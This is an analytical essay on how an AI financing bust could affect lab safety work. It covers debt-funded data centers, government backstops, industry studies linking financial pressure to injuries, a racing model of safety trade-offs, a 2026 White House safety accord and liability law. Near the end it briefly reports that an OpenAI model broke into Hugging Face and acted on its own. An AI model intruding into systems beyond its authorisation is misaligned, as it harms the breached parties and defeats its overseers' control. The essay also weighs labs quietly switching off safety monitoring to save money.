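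Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in October 2025 that an AI bust probably wouldn't cause a systemic crisis. He reasoned that debt wasn't financing the boom, so shareholders would take most of the losses and banks would be largely unharmed. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter lending, would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points, which would be a slowdown rather than a global recession.

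Gourinchas's reason for calm has weakened since then because the boom now depends much more on debt. Both the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, have pointed out this shift. The Bank of England's November warning that trouble could spread closely fits Oracle and CoreWeave, which both borrow against rent that labs have yet to pay.

These institutions warn about what would happen if AI companies disappointed investors, but none has forecast a crash. December 4 was a mild example of such a disappointment, because shareholders lost money but no lender is known to have lost any.

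### How far it resembles the telecom crash

The nearest precedent is the telecom crash of 2000 to 2002. In the late 1990s telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, partly because of a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. Equipment makers lent customers money to buy their equipment, and Lucent, one of the largest, had promised about $8 billion of such financing by 2000. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after an accounting fraud.

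The AI boom combines borrowed money, supplier financing and forecasts of extraordinary growth, as the telecom boom did. But AI's growth has been real so far. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, and the company was short of computers in the third quarter of 2026, whereas telecom companies left most of their new fiber unused.

The builders are also financially stronger on the whole. Alphabet could stop its cash outflow with a fairly small cut in capital spending, which few of the failed telecom companies could have done. CoreWeave looks much more like those companies, and Oracle is somewhere in between.

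Fiber lasts for decades, so the companies that bought it cheaply after the crash could use it for the next generation of internet services. AI chips may be out of date in five years. A lender to a failed data center would therefore have less time to recover its money, though the buildings and their power connections would keep more of their value. But a surplus of chips would disappear faster than the surplus of fiber did, because owners would have to replace the chips sooner.

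### Would governments pay for a rescue?

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, started an argument over public support on November 5, 2025, when she suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government could provide a "backstop", or guarantee, for the borrowing that pays for AI chips. She said this would make loans cheaper and let companies borrow a larger share of the chips' cost.

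A government guarantee can be worth a lot to a borrower even if the government never pays anything. If a company borrowed $100 billion for data centers, it might pay 7% interest without a guarantee and close to the government's own rate of 5% with one. The guarantee would save it about $2 billion a year, and taxpayers would cover the lenders' losses if the company failed.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He said that the United States had at least five major frontier labs and that if one failed, others would take its place.

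A week earlier, however, OpenAI had asked the White House in a letter to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. A tax credit costs the government money even when projects succeed, while a guarantee costs it most when they fail. OpenAI could ask for the credit and reject a bailout without contradicting itself, but both would leave taxpayers paying for part of its expansion.

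Sacks's argument applies more to a lab's users than to its creditors. If OpenAI failed, most ChatGPT users could move to Claude or Gemini within a day, but Oracle couldn't replace a $300 billion customer that quickly. Lenders would therefore probably argue for a rescue, as would officials who feared the lenders' losses would spread to pension funds and insurers. Some officials might also want to save an American lab to help the US stay ahead of China.

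A government could help the financial system without saving the lab. The Federal Reserve can lend to sound banks in a panic, and a bankruptcy court can sell data centers to new owners, who could charge lower rent because they had paid less for them. Creditors and shareholders would still take losses, which would give them a reason to be careful about the next lab's forecasts.

Investors who expected the government to repay them would lend at close to the government's own rate. Oracle's and CoreWeave's borrowing costs in the autumn of 2026 were far above that rate, so their lenders don't seem to be counting on a rescue.

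## What a missed target would do to safety work

A lab that misses its targets may have less money for both safety work and suppliers. Some people who worry about AI expect a shortfall to slow development and give safety research and lawmakers time to catch up. Others expect a struggling lab to lay off safety staff, release models sooner, and sell to customers it would once have refused.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have more than $100 billion in cash, so nobody has seen how a leading lab behaves when it can't pay its bills. The best evidence comes from other industries and from a mathematical model of labs racing each other.

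### Would a shortfall buy time?

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a LessWrong post, makes a strong version of the hopeful case. It predicts that a crash would leave executives short of money and too distracted to fight restrictions, while journalists and the public turned against them. Campaigners could then win rules that the labs are now powerful enough to block.

In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht also expects political attacks once speculative investors pull out, but thinks frontier AI would survive. If so, campaigners might get their chance to win new rules, though the labs would still be building stronger models.

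A crash could also weaken AI safety campaigners. Some donors to their groups own shares in AI companies, and would have less to give when the groups needed it. People who had warned about powerful AI might look foolish to the public after an AI bubble burst. Governments might loosen rules to help the surviving labs. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit from a crash in the long term, and American officials who believed that would be reluctant to slow their own companies further.

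How much a missed target would slow frontier development depends on whether one lab runs short of money or all of them do. When investors learned that OpenAI's sales had stalled, they sold its suppliers' shares and bought Anthropic's. If customers move to another lab, their money pays for that lab's next model, and frontier development may not slow at all. A general fall in demand would slow it more, but the chips would still exist, and a surviving lab could rent them cheaply from the companies that had leased them to a bankrupt competitor.

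Extra time also helps only if people use it for safety work, and the labs employ many of the people who do that work. Suppose a team of 100 researchers needs two years to make a dangerous model safe, and the model is two years away. A shortfall delays the model by a year, but the lab also cuts the team to 50. If half the team takes twice as long, the safeguards take four years, and the model arrives a year before they are ready.

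### Where a lab would look for savings

Dismissing safety staff would save a lab very little. A team of 500, at $1 million a year each, would cost $0.5 billion, about 1% of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. Safety measures that use computing power cost much more. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. A lab that spent $30 billion a year on computing, including monitoring on that scale, could save $5 billion by switching the monitoring off. It could do so without announcing layoffs, so outsiders might not notice.

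Releasing a model early brings in money sooner, so it is more tempting than most cuts. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but it had the money to wait for the next model. A lab with three months of cash left might release a model with the same test results.

Military sales are less likely to rescue a lab. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. One such contract, at its maximum value, would cover less than two days of OpenAI's 2026 cash burn. Contracts would have to become far larger to sustain a lab. Still, a desperate lab might drop its limits on military use to win a government guarantee or loan.

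A failing lab might also sell itself to a competitor, leaving fewer companies in control of the most capable models. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to something similar for safety's sake, promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The buyer in a forced sale would not have to meet that description, because creditors usually want the highest price.

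A lab could make any of these choices without being short of money. OpenAI broke up its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems, in May 2024, when investors were eager to fund the company. If a lab in financial trouble did the same, outsiders would find it hard to tell how much its finances had influenced the decision.

### Profits and safety in other industries

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents, and the link was stronger at smaller carriers. But poor managers might cause both losses and accidents, so the correlation doesn't prove that a shortage of money made flying more dangerous.

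Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) came closer to isolating the effect of money in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. They compared injury rates at American workplaces with their owners' finances, looking for changes in cash that had little to do with how well managers ran the workplace, such as a 2004 tax break that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. Injuries fell when companies received extra cash and rose when they lost cash or had more debt. Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so spending less on safety may have cost shareholders money too.

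In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel studied pressure from forecasts rather than from a shortage of cash. They compared companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The injury rate was about 12% higher in the first group, where about one worker in 24 was injured in a year, compared with one in 27 in the second. The first group also gave employees more work and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include safety training and maintenance.

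If AI labs behave similarly, they will be most tempted to rush a release when doing so could still get them to their target. OpenAI needed to raise sales by 40% in December to meet its year-end forecast, and releasing a model early was unlikely to achieve that. It would have more to gain from rushing in early 2027 if one popular model could produce the growth it wants to show in its prospectus.

The airline result applies less directly to labs. Rose studied established carriers that were supposed to make a profit, whereas labs lose money on purpose while they grow. An operating loss is therefore a poor measure of whether a lab with plenty of cash can afford safety work. Cohn and Wardlaw's measures of debt and cash are better, and by those measures OpenAI was under less pressure in December 2026 than its losses suggest.

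Nobody can apply the 12% figure to AI catastrophes. Factories have enough injuries for researchers to compare rates from year to year, but a lab might cut safety work for years before anything terrible happened, or have a disaster in the first month. Much of the harm could also fall on people who have no dealings with the lab. An airline has a stronger reason to pay for maintenance because it loses its own aircraft and passengers in a crash.

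Caskey and Ozel also found that the link between narrowly meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were stronger and where injury claims raised a company's insurance premiums more. Pressure to meet a forecast therefore does less damage when someone can resist it or make the company pay for the harm. AI researchers can resist by leaving for a rival, but that gets harder if all the labs are laying people off.

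### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model of competing labs. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety.

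A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, while a team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by *d*. The next team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It will prefer to overtake if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the safest level the leader can choose and still win is

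$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{e}\right).$$

A leader can be completely safe when it is far ahead, but a close rival forces it to take risks it would rather avoid.

More rivals usually mean a closer race. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). The gap falls from 0.33 with two teams to 0.17 with five, and at full enmity the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

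An extra team can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and hardly minds losing. The best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two, so it can give up more of its advantage for safety.

### When the racing labs run short of money

The model doesn't include budgets, but a shortage of money would plausibly change two of its quantities. A lab that buys less computing power becomes less capable, and a lab that will go bankrupt unless it wins cares more about losing. The table starts with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5.

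| Change | Lead | Trailing lab's enmity | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Trailing lab loses 0.1 of capability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Leading lab loses 0.1 of capability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Trailing lab becomes desperate | 0.3 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Trailing lab loses 0.1 and becomes desperate | 0.4 | 0.75 | 47% |

A shortfall at the trailing lab makes the race safer if it only slows that lab down. But if the lab also becomes desperate, the danger can increase even though the leader is further ahead, because the leader expects its rival to take more risks and so takes more itself. A shortfall at the leading lab is worse, since it brings the two closer together.

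If both labs lose the same amount of capability, the lead and the danger stay the same. The model doesn't represent time, so it can't show whether safety researchers would make good use of the extra time in a slower race. If a bankrupt lab leaves the race, the remaining labs will usually have less reason to hurry. But a buyer that takes over the bankrupt lab's researchers and chips might catch up with the leader and make the race closer.

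The model fits best where safety measures drive a lab's customers away, as a long delay would. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said after a White House meeting in September that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". That is true only of safeguards that customers want.

### What six companies promised the White House

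At that meeting, on September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised controls that track what their models can do and stop those models from hacking, a dedicated team to run the controls, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already followed several of these practices.

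The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines the companies had agreed to. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
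| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a lab could keep its promise by hiring one in December and still release several models before the auditor reported anything.

Executives can also ignore good advice from an internal team. Duball notes that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Executives had wanted faster testing, according to company emails the newspaper saw. The published terms do not appear to let the new teams stop a release.

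Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also leaves open who may conduct an audit and what makes an auditor independent. A lab could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or exclude the largest risks from the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the objection is sound. Tom Wheeler (2026) of the Brookings Institution objects more broadly, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, that the companies can decide how much oversight they get.

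An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, supports these objections. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

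Under the accord, labs hire their own auditors. A lab short of money would have more reason to want a favorable report, and an auditor afraid of losing the contract would have more reason to write one. Paying auditors from a shared fund and assigning them to labs at random would remove much of that pressure, although few firms yet have the skills to audit a frontier model.

Londono (2026) is more favorable, calling the accord a positive step toward self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The accord's public deadlines do make a broken promise easier to spot. An auditor who has seen a lab's controls is also harder to fool later, if the lab lets the auditor return.

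### Does anything bind a lab that wants to cut corners?

Trump called the voluntary AI safety accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Federal vetting before release is voluntary too. Newsday (2026) reports that under an order Trump signed in June, the government can examine an advanced model's national security risks for up to a month before its release, but only if the developer takes part. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president in September to publish the rules for these reviews.

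Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A single fine would do little to deter a lab that could save $5 billion by switching off its monitoring. The lab could also avoid the fine by weakening its framework first, as long as it published and explained the change. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause shows how large such a change can be.

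The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For OpenAI, the maximum would be about $1 billion, based on its expected 2026 revenue. A fine that large would matter to the lab, but the Commission would first have to find out what safety work the lab had stopped doing and show that stopping it broke the law.

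Courts can make a lab pay damages after someone is harmed. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs argue that the model acting on its own doesn't excuse the company. Companies that sell shares to the public can also be sued if they mislead investors about their safety controls. That gives Anthropic a reason to be honest about weak controls, though not necessarily to improve them.

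Legal liability deters a company less as it approaches bankruptcy, which the economist Steven Shavell (1986) called the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a lab is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. If the lab has $130 billion, its expected cost is $1 billion. If it has only $5 billion left, it can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $50 million. It would then take the risk for $100 million of extra profit, even though the expected damage to everyone else is about ten times that profit.

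Regulators deal with this problem in other dangerous industries by requiring companies to carry insurance or set money aside in advance. American nuclear plant operators, for example, must have liability insurance before they can run a reactor. Neither the accord nor California's law requires anything similar of AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic now have enough cash for large damages claims to deter them, but that deterrent would weaken with every quarter of losses after a missed target.
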